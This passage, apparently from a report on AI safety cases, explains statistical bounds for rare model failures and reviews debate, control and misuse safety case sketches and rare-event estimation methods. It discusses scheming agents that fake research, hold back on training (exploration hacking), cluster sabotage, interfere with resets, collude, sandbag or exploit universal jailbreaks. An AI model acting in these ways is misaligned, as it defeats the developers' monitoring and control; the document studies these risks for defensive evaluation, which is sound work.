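Whether a bound is low enough also depends on what the system replaces. Littlewood and Strigini note that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because human surgeons make mistakes too. Zhao and colleagues discuss the same comparison for self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and showing with 95% confidence that a car does no worse takes 275 million miles without a fatality. If a fleet then drove 10 billion miles, the bound would allow up to 109 expected fatal events. A regulator might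 accept that number because human drivers would cause about as many over the same distance. Some engineers have proposed that self-driving cars should be 100 times safer than human drivers, which would require a test 100 times longer.

Kaur shows how the cost of a mistake can enter the calculation explicitly. The developer compares an unacceptable failure rate with an acceptable one, here half as high, and starts with even odds between them. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as delaying a safe one, the clean run has to shift the odds to at least 100 to 1 in favor of the acceptable rate. This takes the following number of clean trials:

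| Unacceptable rate | Acceptable rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 92,097 |

A run of 3,000 trials with no failures shifts the odds toward a failure rate of one in 2,000, rather than one in 1,000, by a factor of only 4.5. By Kaur's rule, that is enough to deploy only if the unsafe deployment would be at most 4.5 times as bad as the delay.

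Raising the cost ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of trials needed, because that number grows with the logarithm of the ratio. Lowering the acceptable rate tenfold requires ten times as many trials. The acceptable rate is therefore the more important choice for a catastrophic harm. If a developer accepted a rate of one in 2,000, a model at that rate would still produce about 5,000 harmful outputs over 10 million queries, whatever the cost ratio.

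### When failures come together

The formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes that deployment queries are independent. But if each of N queries has probability p of causing harm, the expected number of failures is Np, even if failures tend to come in large groups.

Groups can form in several ways. A service might store one harmful answer and send it to everyone who asks the same question, or a damaged search index might give the model wrong information in thousands of conversations at once. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* mentions shared model state and temporary server problems as other possible causes.

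Suppose p is one in a million, so that the expected number of harmful outputs in 10 million queries is 10. The chances of seeing any, or very many, depend heavily on how the failures arrive:

| How failures arrive | At least 1 | At least 100 | At least 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | over 99.99% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| In groups of 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | practically 0% |
| In groups of 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

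Grouping makes a deployment with no failures more likely, because the same average number of failures is concentrated in fewer events. In these examples, the formula for independent failures therefore overstates the risk when a single failure is a catastrophe, but greatly understates it when the developer can handle failures in small numbers. For example, a support team that can correct 10 wrong answers a month may be overwhelmed by 10,000 in an afternoon.

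The chance of at least one failure is never higher than Np, however the failures are related, so a developer who is unsure about dependence can use Np as an upper bound. Showing that Np is at most 0.05 is enough to claim at least a 95% chance of no harmful output. This takes 60N clean trials, slightly more than the 58N needed when deployment queries are assumed to be independent. The test trials still have to be independent.

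No such shortcut exists for the chance that many failures occur together. A test with independent trials measures how often single queries fail, not whether failures in deployment will coincide. The developer has to assess that from the design of the service, such as which answers it stores and which tools all conversations share.

Dependence between a model's failures and its safeguards' failures changes the expected number of harmful outputs that reach users. Suppose the model fails on one query in 1,000 and a monitor misses one harmful output in 100. If the two fail independently, about 100 harmful outputs in 10 million queries get through. But if the queries that cause the model to fail are also hard for the monitor, and it misses half of those failures, about 5,000 get through.

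Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem for systems that run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, so that one can work when another fails. In experiments, the combination was more reliable than a single version, but much less reliable than it would have been if the versions had failed independently. Different teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were harder for every version. A developer who wants to multiply the model's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate therefore has to measure the miss rate on the model's own failures, which isn't possible if testing produced no failures.

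### Which claims a clean run supports

The table below gives the strongest of these claims that a run without failures supports at 95% confidence, for deployments of three sizes. "Expected" means the average number of harmful outputs, and the percentages are the chances of having none. All entries depend only on the ratio of n to N, so a deployment ten times larger needs ten times as many trials for the same claim. If the test found one failure, the expected numbers are 1.6 times as high, and with two failures they are 2.1 times as high.

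| Clean trials (n) | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 | N = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | At most 1 expected | At most 100 expected | At most 10,000 expected |
| 60,000 | At least 95% chance of none | At most 5 expected | At most 500 expected |
| 300,000 | At least 99% chance of none | At most 1 expected | At most 100 expected |
| 6 million | At least 99.95% chance of none | At least 95% chance of none | At most 5 expected |
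| 30 million | At least 99.99% chance of none | At least 99% chance of none | At most 1 expected |
| 600 million | Over 99.99% chance of none | At least 99.95% chance of none | At least 95% chance of none |

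## How published safety case sketches use failure rates

A safety case has to turn a failure rate into a claim that nothing unacceptable will happen. Of the three published sketches discussed here, one takes its failure rate from a theory of training, one takes it from staged attempts to cause harm, and one replaces the rate with an estimate of expected damage. They could instead have calculated a Clopper-Pearson bound from a test run with no failures and scaled it up to the deployment, but none of them does.

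### The four claims of the debate sketch

In the debate-based sketch of May 2025, Buhl and colleagues consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacenter. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, take out something like a research paper and reset the datacenter. One run would replace one to two weeks of human work, so people can't easily check whether the answer is right.

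Debate is the proposed way around this problem. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a model that imitates human judges decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The authors call the agent honest if its outputs are correct, and they rest the safety case on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game, where neither could earn much more reward by changing its policy.
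2. Near that equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising above a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, because effective sabotage takes at least Z bad actions.

### Where the error rate comes from

A developer can't measure ε′ by running 3,000 trials and counting the errors, because nobody can grade the answers reliably. Using debate as the grader would not help, since the count would leave out the errors that debate misses. The grader's sensitivity to those errors is zero, so no number of clean trials gives a bound.

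Buhl and colleagues therefore want to derive ε′ from theory. They imagine a process M that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge assess every branch. M would be far too impractical to run. A real debate follows only one path through these arguments, much as a game of Go follows one path through the possible moves and still gives evidence of who plays better. The developer would have to prove that debate gives the same answers as a slightly altered version of M, and then argue that all such versions are right on most questions. The system may be wrong on the remaining questions.

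Each step could fail. A dishonest debater might win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a realistic amount of time. Small changes to M might alter its answers. The judges might share a bias, which would not average out over training as random mistakes do.

The argument uses ordinary test results at a lower level. The authors suggest holding trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics, to measure how often human judges err. If judges decided 3,000 independent debates correctly, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 1,000 on their error rate for similar questions. But the authors warn that results from mathematics may not carry over to questions without checkable answers. They also see no easy way to say how much systematic error would be acceptable.

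The first claim has a larger gap, because a model could avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. One proposed check is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, then probably neither debater was holding back. The sketch lists several such ideas but does not show how to get a robust guarantee from any of them.

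The third claim relies on more training instead of a measurement. Every answer and action goes through debate, and the developer retrains the model every k steps. A bound from testing does not carry over to an updated model, so the developer would have to show that updates come often enough and reach every copy of the model.

The paper concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques." Experiments have shown that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information the judges lack, but have not yet shown this for debates without such an advantage. No developer can currently give a defensible value for ε, so the values in the examples below are only illustrations.

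### From an error rate to sabotage

The fourth claim connects the error rate to harm. Buhl and colleagues can't tell which errors the training signal misses, so they assume that every error does as much damage as a capable saboteur could manage. Even then, they argue, the agent has to take many bad actions to produce a convincing false paper. The developer would estimate Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could produce one, and compare it with the number expected in one run.

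Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, ε is 0.001 and Z is 30. The expected number of bad actions is 10. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about 2.5 in 10 million. But the same average of 10 per run can arise in other ways:

| How the bad actions are spread over runs | Chance that a run has at least 30 |
|---|---|
| Independently | 2.5 in 10 million |
| One run in 1,000 consists entirely of bad actions | 1 in 1,000 |
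| One run in three has exactly 30, the others none | 1 in 3 |
| Every run has exactly 10 | 0 |

A model that makes accidental mistakes might resemble the first row. A scheming model has reason to save its bad actions for runs in which it can complete its plan, so it would be closer to the second or third row.

The third row is the worst case. The chance of reaching Z is at most the expected number of bad actions divided by Z, here 10/30, however the errors are spread. To get this worst case down to one in 1,000, ε would have to be 3 in a million instead of one in 1,000.

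Whether the argument works therefore depends on what ε limits. If ε is a cap on every run, as in the last row, no run can reach 30 and the developer needs no probability calculation. If it is an average over many runs, the developer also needs evidence about how errors cluster.

The result is also very sensitive to ε. With independent errors, the chance of reaching 30 rises to about 2% at ε = 0.002 and to about one half at ε = 0.003. Someone who is 99% sure that ε is 0.001, and gives the remaining 1% to 0.003, should put the chance of sabotage at about 0.5%, some 20,000 times the figure in the first row. The authors phrase their claims as true or false to keep the sketch readable. For a real safety case they would prefer probabilities, with distributions over ε and Z.

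Z is also hard to estimate. Training during deployment might make the agent more capable, so it needs fewer bad actions. The agent might also mislead its readers with many statements that are technically true.

The calculation covers one run at a time, so the runs must be isolated from each other. In the example, three runs that could build on each other's work would contain 30 bad actions on average, so the developer resets the agent and the datacenter after each run. Buhl and colleagues point out that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same model.

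### Adding up the damage

In a footnote, the authors also give a version that adds up losses instead of asking whether a run reaches Z. It limits the system's regret, which is the value lost compared with what an aligned system would have achieved:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

- ρ is the most that any single decision can cost.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in steps.
- T is the total number of steps.
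- ε′ is the error rate from the second claim.
- O(…) means that the loss grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor.

The first term covers losses while the model is still adapting. It grows with the square root of T, so its average per step shrinks over time. The second term covers errors that the training signal never corrects. It is the expected number of these errors, ε′T, multiplied by the largest possible loss from each.

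If k = 10 and ε′ = 0.001, then ignoring the constant factor, the first term is 1,000ρ after 10,000 steps and the second is 10ρ. Both reach 100,000ρ after 100 million steps, and the second term is larger from then on. Faster retraining therefore helps most early in a deployment, but a long deployment needs a lower error rate.

The bound is useful only in a low-stakes setting, as the researcher Paul Christiano defines it. In such a setting, ρk is small compared with the total value at stake, so the system can't do much damage before the next round of training corrects it. If one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ would equal the total value at stake, and the bound would be too loose to be reassuring even with a tiny ε′.

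In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails by definition, since a few bad actions are enough to cause a disaster. The third fails too, because retraining comes too late to prevent the first disaster. Buhl and colleagues suggest generating many candidate actions and applying the training methods to those before the system carries any out. They also hope that tools for detecting exploration hacking could find situations where the model would misbehave, and that human judges are less likely to miss severe errors. They say they are far from confident in these ideas. The low-stakes version might still cover something important, such as early AI systems doing alignment research under careful restrictions.

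### Catching the first attempt

Clymer and colleagues come closer to using a sampled failure rate in their 2024 framework for safety cases. They want to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a deployment is below a limit such as 0.1%. They object to the formula for independent failures because a developer would step in after a failed attempt, so they use a different calculation.

In their simplest example, the developer withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one of them making a competent attempt at catastrophe. The systems then cause a catastrophe only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches any. If attempts are independent, the probability of this, once attempts begin, is

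P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

An attempt can also fail unnoticed, and the system can then try again. The formula leaves out these attempts because they don't determine whether the system eventually succeeds or is caught first.

Suppose 1% of attempts succeed and the developer catches the other 99%. If nothing changed after a failed attempt, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one catastrophe. With the withdrawal policy, the chance is 1%, because the first attempt decides the outcome. A larger deployment still makes that first attempt more likely.

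Developers would estimate the two probabilities by building realistic test environments and having the AI system pursue the best available strategies for causing harm. They would record how often it succeeds and how often they catch it. Because these are sampled frequencies, a binomial bound would fit, but the paper's main text does not give one.

If the developer stages 200 independent attempts and catches every one, the 95% upper bound on the rate at which attempts succeed is 1.5%. To bring the overall risk below 0.1%, the developer would also have to show that the chance of any competent attempt in deployment is below about 7%. Without that argument, it would have to stage about 3,000 attempts and catch them all.

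Such a bound doesn't cover strategies the testers failed to think of. Real attempts also may not be independent, since a system that fails unnoticed can learn about the controls. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the system a generous number of failed practice attempts before measuring its success rate. The argument therefore depends on the observed frequencies, how good the staged attacks are, and whether the developer would really withdraw the systems.

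### Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards

Clymer and colleagues recommend redundancy, which can make the calculated failure rate very low. In their example of an agent monitored by other models, three models would have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe. If each fails on one query in 1,000 and the failures are independent, all three fail together on one query in a billion.

Demonstrating that rate directly would take 3 billion clean trials. Testing the three models separately seems to take far fewer. Even after the developer splits the 5% error allowance among the models, about 4,100 clean trials per model are enough to bound each model's rate at one in 1,000.

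Almost all of this saving comes from assuming independence. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a jailbreak that works on all three models. The models would then fail together at least 10,000 times as often as multiplying their failure rates would give. In 10 million queries, that means about 100 joint failures instead of the expected 0.01. The separate tests would probably miss the problem, since 4,100 randomly drawn queries have a 96% chance of not including the jailbreak. To bound joint failures at one in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 trials of the complete system without one.

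Clymer and colleagues don't rely on multiplication alone. They recommend listing everything that could make the models fail together and arguing that each cause is unlikely. Their list includes:

- similar mistakes caused by similar training data
- a strategy that gets past every watchdog
- a jailbreak that works on all the models
- a hidden trigger that someone planted during training
- models that pretend to be safe and wait for a chance to act together.

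Developers can test for the first of these by training the watchdogs on different data and checking whether their mistakes still coincide. The last is much harder to rule out, and the authors expect that some arguments against it will require major advances in understanding how models work internally.

They rate the maximum strength of this type of argument as moderate, because nobody can be sure the list is complete. They consider the argument particularly doubtful for a single agent with its watchdogs, since the models see many of the same inputs. A joint failure would be more surprising in a larger organization of AI systems that check each other.

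The debate sketch has the same problem. A checker model debates the agent's finished paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 50% chance of passing each debate independently, one in 1,024 would pass ten debates. But a paper with a flaw that debate cannot detect would pass all ten, and a saboteur would look for such a flaw. Buhl and colleagues therefore rely on threat modeling, a systematic study of what an attacker could do, to argue that the agent could not produce such a paper.

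### Expected harm instead of a failure rate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that has to show its AI assistant would add little damage by helping people who want to do harm. The expected extra damage, measured for example in deaths or dollars per year, must stay below a set limit. The people considered are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

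The authors calculate the risk as

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) is the distribution of time that people are willing to invest. The integral is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. The developer calculates R for a world with the protected assistant and for a world without any assistant, and the difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

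The formula represents safeguards by the delay they cause. A red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each member takes. Suppose a novice would need answers to 60 requests and could use two answers a day, so the work would take 30 days with an unprotected assistant. If getting past the safeguards adds 20 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 50 days, and some people will have given up by then.

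Suppose there are 50 attempts a year, a successful one causes $1 billion of damage, and the average chance of success is as follows:

| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected damage per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | $50 million | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | $500 million | $450 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | $100 million | $50 million |

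The calculation uses the time the red team takes to get answers, not a failure rate per query or a binomial bound. If the red team gets no answers at all, the developer has no times to enter and must extrapolate. A version of the rule of three covers this case if the chance of success per hour is constant. If 20 testers spend 100 hours each without success, the 95% upper bound is 3 successes in 2,000 hours, or one in about 670 hours. But the chance is unlikely to be constant, because testers learn as they go and one of them might discover a universal jailbreak, a method that works on every request.

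The speed of the developer's response matters more here than any single test. In one simulation by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, a universal jailbreak appears after release and the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a developer that fixes the problem or restricts access within one month stays below it. A month would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause within a few days.

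Expert judgment supports most of the rest. It is the only evidence in the example that the test requests resemble those of real attackers and that the assumptions and inputs of the damage calculation are cautious enough. The authors describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They think it is better than no model, but advise caution if the conclusion depends on its details.

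### What developers disclose

Kaur reviewed nine documents, from OpenAI's GPT-4 report of 2023 to Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. The other documents describe GPT-4o and models from the Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Kaur does not name that result, but the 4 flagged prompts out of 328 for Claude 2 would match. The review is preliminary and does not cover disclosures for models released since May 2025.

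Kaur also wants developers to say when a harm is too rare for testing to be decisive. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish a certain failure rate from one half as high and can run at most 100,000 trials. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even seeing no failures would shift the odds between the two rates by less than a factor of two. For such a harm, the developer should state that a test with no failures can't certify the model and should name the other evidence the safety case relies on.

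### An outside review of a published case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for an actual model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this. DeepMind used Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on test tasks to argue that it did not have both.

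*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review of this argument that took about four person-months. The review found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that matters, that the model lacks them in deployment.

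The reviewers considered expressing the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results are if the claim is true with how probable they are if it is false. They decided against publishing numbers because the inputs would be highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlap. A more precise calculation also wouldn't resolve the main disagreement, which was about whether the tasks measure the right abilities and whether the results carry over to real use.

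A binomial bound would have the same weakness. If a model never succeeded in 10 stealth tasks run 100 times each, the upper bound would be 0.3% if each run counts as a trial and 26% if each task does. Neither figure shows that a model needs to pass such tasks to do harm inside a company. Barrett and colleagues also judged that DeepMind's stealth tests amount to fewer independent tests than their total number, and noted that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed.

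They then questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither failure required concealment, so even perfect evidence that a model lacks stealth would not rule out accidents like these.

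The published case also lacks the information needed to turn a failure rate into a risk. DeepMind did not define severe harm, and it listed possible objections to its argument without estimating how much risk they left. The reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees, and nobody can estimate N without knowing this.

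Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and were unsure whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. They held it to the standard for a deployment decision. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and attributed the argument's gaps to the state of the field.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concerns the training period, when a bound from testing becomes outdated even faster because each update changes the model. A developer would have to either keep testing throughout training or show that training itself keeps the failure rate low. The debate sketch still lacks a proof of the latter.

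## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

A pass-or-fail test treats every pass alike. Suppose models A and B each answer 3,000 prompts without a harmful response. Model A's riskiest prompt had a 20% chance of producing a harmful response, while model B's had a chance of one in a billion. The rule of three gives both models an upper bound of one in 1,000, even though A was far more likely to fail the test.

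Several research groups try to recover this lost information by measuring how close a model comes to failing and using the near misses to estimate failure rates far below 1/n.

Estimating a failure rate too small to observe always requires an extra assumption. Even if a tester knew the exact chance of harm for each of 3,000 random prompts, that knowledge alone could not lower the bound below one in 1,000. One query in 1,000 might produce harm every time, and a random sample of 3,000 would miss all such queries 5% of the time. To claim a lower rate, the tester has to assume that the tested prompts provide some information about the untested ones.

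### Elicitation probabilities and a straight line

Jones and colleagues start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the behavior. A language model writes one token at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. A tester who can read these values can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a chosen harmful sentence to get the chance that the model would write that sentence. This requires no sampled answers, even if the chance is one in a billion.

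The researchers convert each elicitation probability q into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln q)

Riskier queries have higher scores. A probability of one in a million gives −2.63, 1% gives −1.53 and 50% gives 0.37.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and then extend the line. The score that one query in R exceeds is the one at which S equals 1/R. Since ln(1/R) is −ln R, this gives

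−ln R = aψ + b

ψ = −(ln R + b)/a

and q = e^(−e^(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

The formula in the paper has ln R − b instead of ln R + b, which is almost certainly a misprint. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the same formula with the plus sign in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

Suppose the top 1 in 100 test queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least one in 10,000. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, and it continues as follows:

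| Query | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.22% (forecast) |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% (forecast) |
| Top 1 in 10,000,000 | −0.60 | 16% (forecast) |

The forecast is easy to check by hand, because each tenfold step multiplies the exponent of q by the same factor. Here the exponent goes from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds, then to −2.67 and −1.78, and 10^−1.78 is 1.7%. With the misprinted sign, the formula gives 99.6% for that query and 98.6% for the top 1 in 100, which the tester measured at one in a million.

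If the line continues to hold beyond the last measured point, the average elicitation probability over all queries is about 1.3 in a million. A deployment of 10 million queries would then produce about 13 harmful outputs, compared with the upper bound of 10,000 from 3,000 trials with no failures. But more than 90% of those 13 would come from queries beyond the last measured point.

The result also depends heavily on a few measurements. If the measured rate for the top 1 in 1,000 had been one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the top 1 in 10 million would fall from 16% to 0.4%.

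### Why the tail might be straight

Jones and colleagues base the line on extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs. For many distributions, the highest value in a large sample approximately follows one of three curves, and one of these is the Gumbel distribution. If the highest scores follow a Gumbel curve with location μ and scale β, the share of queries above a high score ψ is about

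S(ψ) = e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)

Its logarithm is a straight line with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. Putting these into the formula above gives ψ = μ + β ln R, which confirms the plus sign.

The theory does not guarantee that the Gumbel curve is the right one of the three. The researchers argue for it by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the average error falls steadily as developers add computing power. They expect a similar pattern when searching more queries for the riskiest one, because that is also a kind of optimization. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the line bends for several common distributions. If the scores follow a bell curve, for instance, the line is only approximately straight over a limited range.

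### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained not to refuse wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. They measured how likely four models were to give one specific harmful sentence, or a keyword in it. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not yet had chat and safety training.

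They then split the queries into small test sets and larger simulated deployments. Most tests had 100 to 1,000 queries, and the deployments had 10,000 to 500,000. For comparison, they also made forecasts with a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives the typical error of each method as a multiple of the true value, averaged on a logarithmic scale:

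| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the deployment | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance that the deployment produces the harmful sentence at least once | 19 times | 330 times |

The straight-line forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the typical error, a factor of 47, describes the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the typical error from a factor of about 105 to 22.

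The direction of the error also matters for safety, because an underestimate is falsely reassuring. The straight line underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, and the log-normal method 72% of the time. An unbiased method would do so half the time, so the straight line errs toward caution. But its forecasts come with no confidence level, and the paper leaves uncertainty estimates to future work.

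A second set of experiments concerned models that act against their developers' wishes. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a business customer gives a model, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were typically within 15% of the actual value, and the log-normal forecasts were within about 32%. These probabilities were much larger than those in the first experiments. The researchers also caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it would do in an open-ended task.

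Both sets of experiments measured the probability of an exact output. A harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so the researchers also sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were typically off by no more than a factor of 1.5. When some deployment query had an elicitation probability above 50% but no test query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

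Sampling brings back the original problem of failure rates too small to observe. If a query has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, 100 answers will show no harm 99% of the time, and the tester will have no score to plot. A developer must therefore either settle for the probability of one exact wording or have queries that already fail occasionally.

All these forecasts assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the usual tests, whereas going from 3,000 test queries to 10 million means extending the line by a factor of about 3,300.

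### New tests in 2026

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They measured the chance that a response begins with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest chances was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

In one example, the line was fitted to 250 prompts, and its forecast for the riskiest of 2,050 others was about 60 times too low. The deployment was only eight times larger than the test. This example was chosen to show a large error, so it is not typical.

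They trace the errors to three causes:

- **Noise in the highest scores.** The ten highest scores vary by chance, and the usual way of placing them on the graph makes the forecast too high on average. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw fewer underestimates than overestimates.
- **A curved tail.** If the true curve bends, the forecast can be too high or too low.
- **A missing kind of query.** Some kinds are common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test. The line then describes only the other kinds, and the forecast is too low.

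A kind of query missing from the test is the most worrying problem because it can occur even when the test and deployment distributions are identical. Suppose one query in 20,000 contains a certain coded request, and the model complies half the time. A random test of 3,000 queries has an 86% chance of containing none of these requests. The deployment of 10 million queries would contain about 500 and produce about 250 harmful outputs, compared with the 13 forecast in the earlier example. The rule of three still holds, since 250 is far below its upper bound of 10,000.

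Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting formula can reliably estimate rare failure rates if a model's behavior on common queries carries little information about its behavior on rare ones. They propose training the model to be predictable instead. During training, they repeatedly split the inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment result from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the error. To stop the model from becoming predictable by becoming more dangerous, they keep only adjustments that would lower a risk score.

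In a game where the model must never reveal a password, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model, which reduces the error before squaring by a factor of only about 1.8. The developer would also have to show that the training made the model predictable on kinds of queries absent from the training.

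Angell and colleagues report a better result for extreme value theory. They find that accurate harm probabilities for one set of queries can predict both the average and the worst-case harm on unseen queries. Their input is the probability of any harmful response, while Jones and colleagues use the probability of one chosen sentence.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Angell and colleagues estimate that probability with importance sampling. They draw responses from an unsafe version of the model, which produces harm far more often, and then correct for the difference between the two models.

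Let x be a response, and let h(x) be 1 if the grader counts it as harmful and 0 if not. The estimate is the average, over responses from the unsafe version, of

[probability of x under the real model ÷ probability of x under the unsafe version] × h(x)

Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer to a query once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe version does so half the time. Out of 500 responses from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful. Each harmful response is about 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the real model, so it counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The total is 250/5,000 = 0.05 failures in 500 responses, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 responses from the real model would have only about a 5% chance of finding at least one harmful answer.

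The researchers build the unsafe version by steering. They record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on sets of safe and unsafe examples. The difference between the two sets' averages points toward unsafe behavior, and adding it to the activations while the model writes makes harmful output more likely. To keep the unsafe version close to the real model, they can blend the two models' probabilities or switch back to the real model after the first few tokens. They choose these settings using 10% of the queries.

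On five small open models, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The researchers checked it against 10,000 ordinary responses per query, which is too few to confirm an estimate far below one in 10,000.

The estimate is correct on average, but a single run can be far off. Suppose half of the real model's harmful answers to the query are in code, and the unsafe version writes such an answer only once in a million tries. With 500 responses per run, 99.95% of runs would include no coded harmful answers, and their estimates would be about half the true rate. In the remaining runs, a single such answer would count as 50 failures and raise the estimate to about 10%. A developer who sees a stable estimate across several runs therefore can't be sure that it covers every kind of harm.

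Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a query could change its probability of producing harm by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about another, so a claim about deployment still needs a representative sample of queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum warn that importance sampling may itself be dangerous if the failures are severe, because it causes many of them on purpose. Harmful text can be contained in the laboratory, but an agent with working tools could do real damage during the test.

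### Rare inputs in very small models

Angell and colleagues fix the query and sample the model's answer at random. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already studied the opposite case, in which the input is sampled at random and the model always gives its most likely answer. They call the problem low-probability estimation, and later work uses the benchmark they set up.

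Their models are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, but with only one, two or four layers. The inputs are random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as Python code or Spanish text. The task is to estimate how often a chosen token is the model's most likely next token. The researchers picked tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They established the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls.

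"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two ways to estimate how often a model produces a given rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, samples them more often than they would normally occur, and corrects the estimate for the extra sampling. Activation extrapolation records the model's activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach the region that produces the token, so it doesn't need to find an input that does.

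The better extrapolation method splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 inputs, this creates about 4.3 billion artificial activations, enough to estimate a rate of one in a billion. The calculation is correct only if the two parts are independent, but the method uses parts chosen to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

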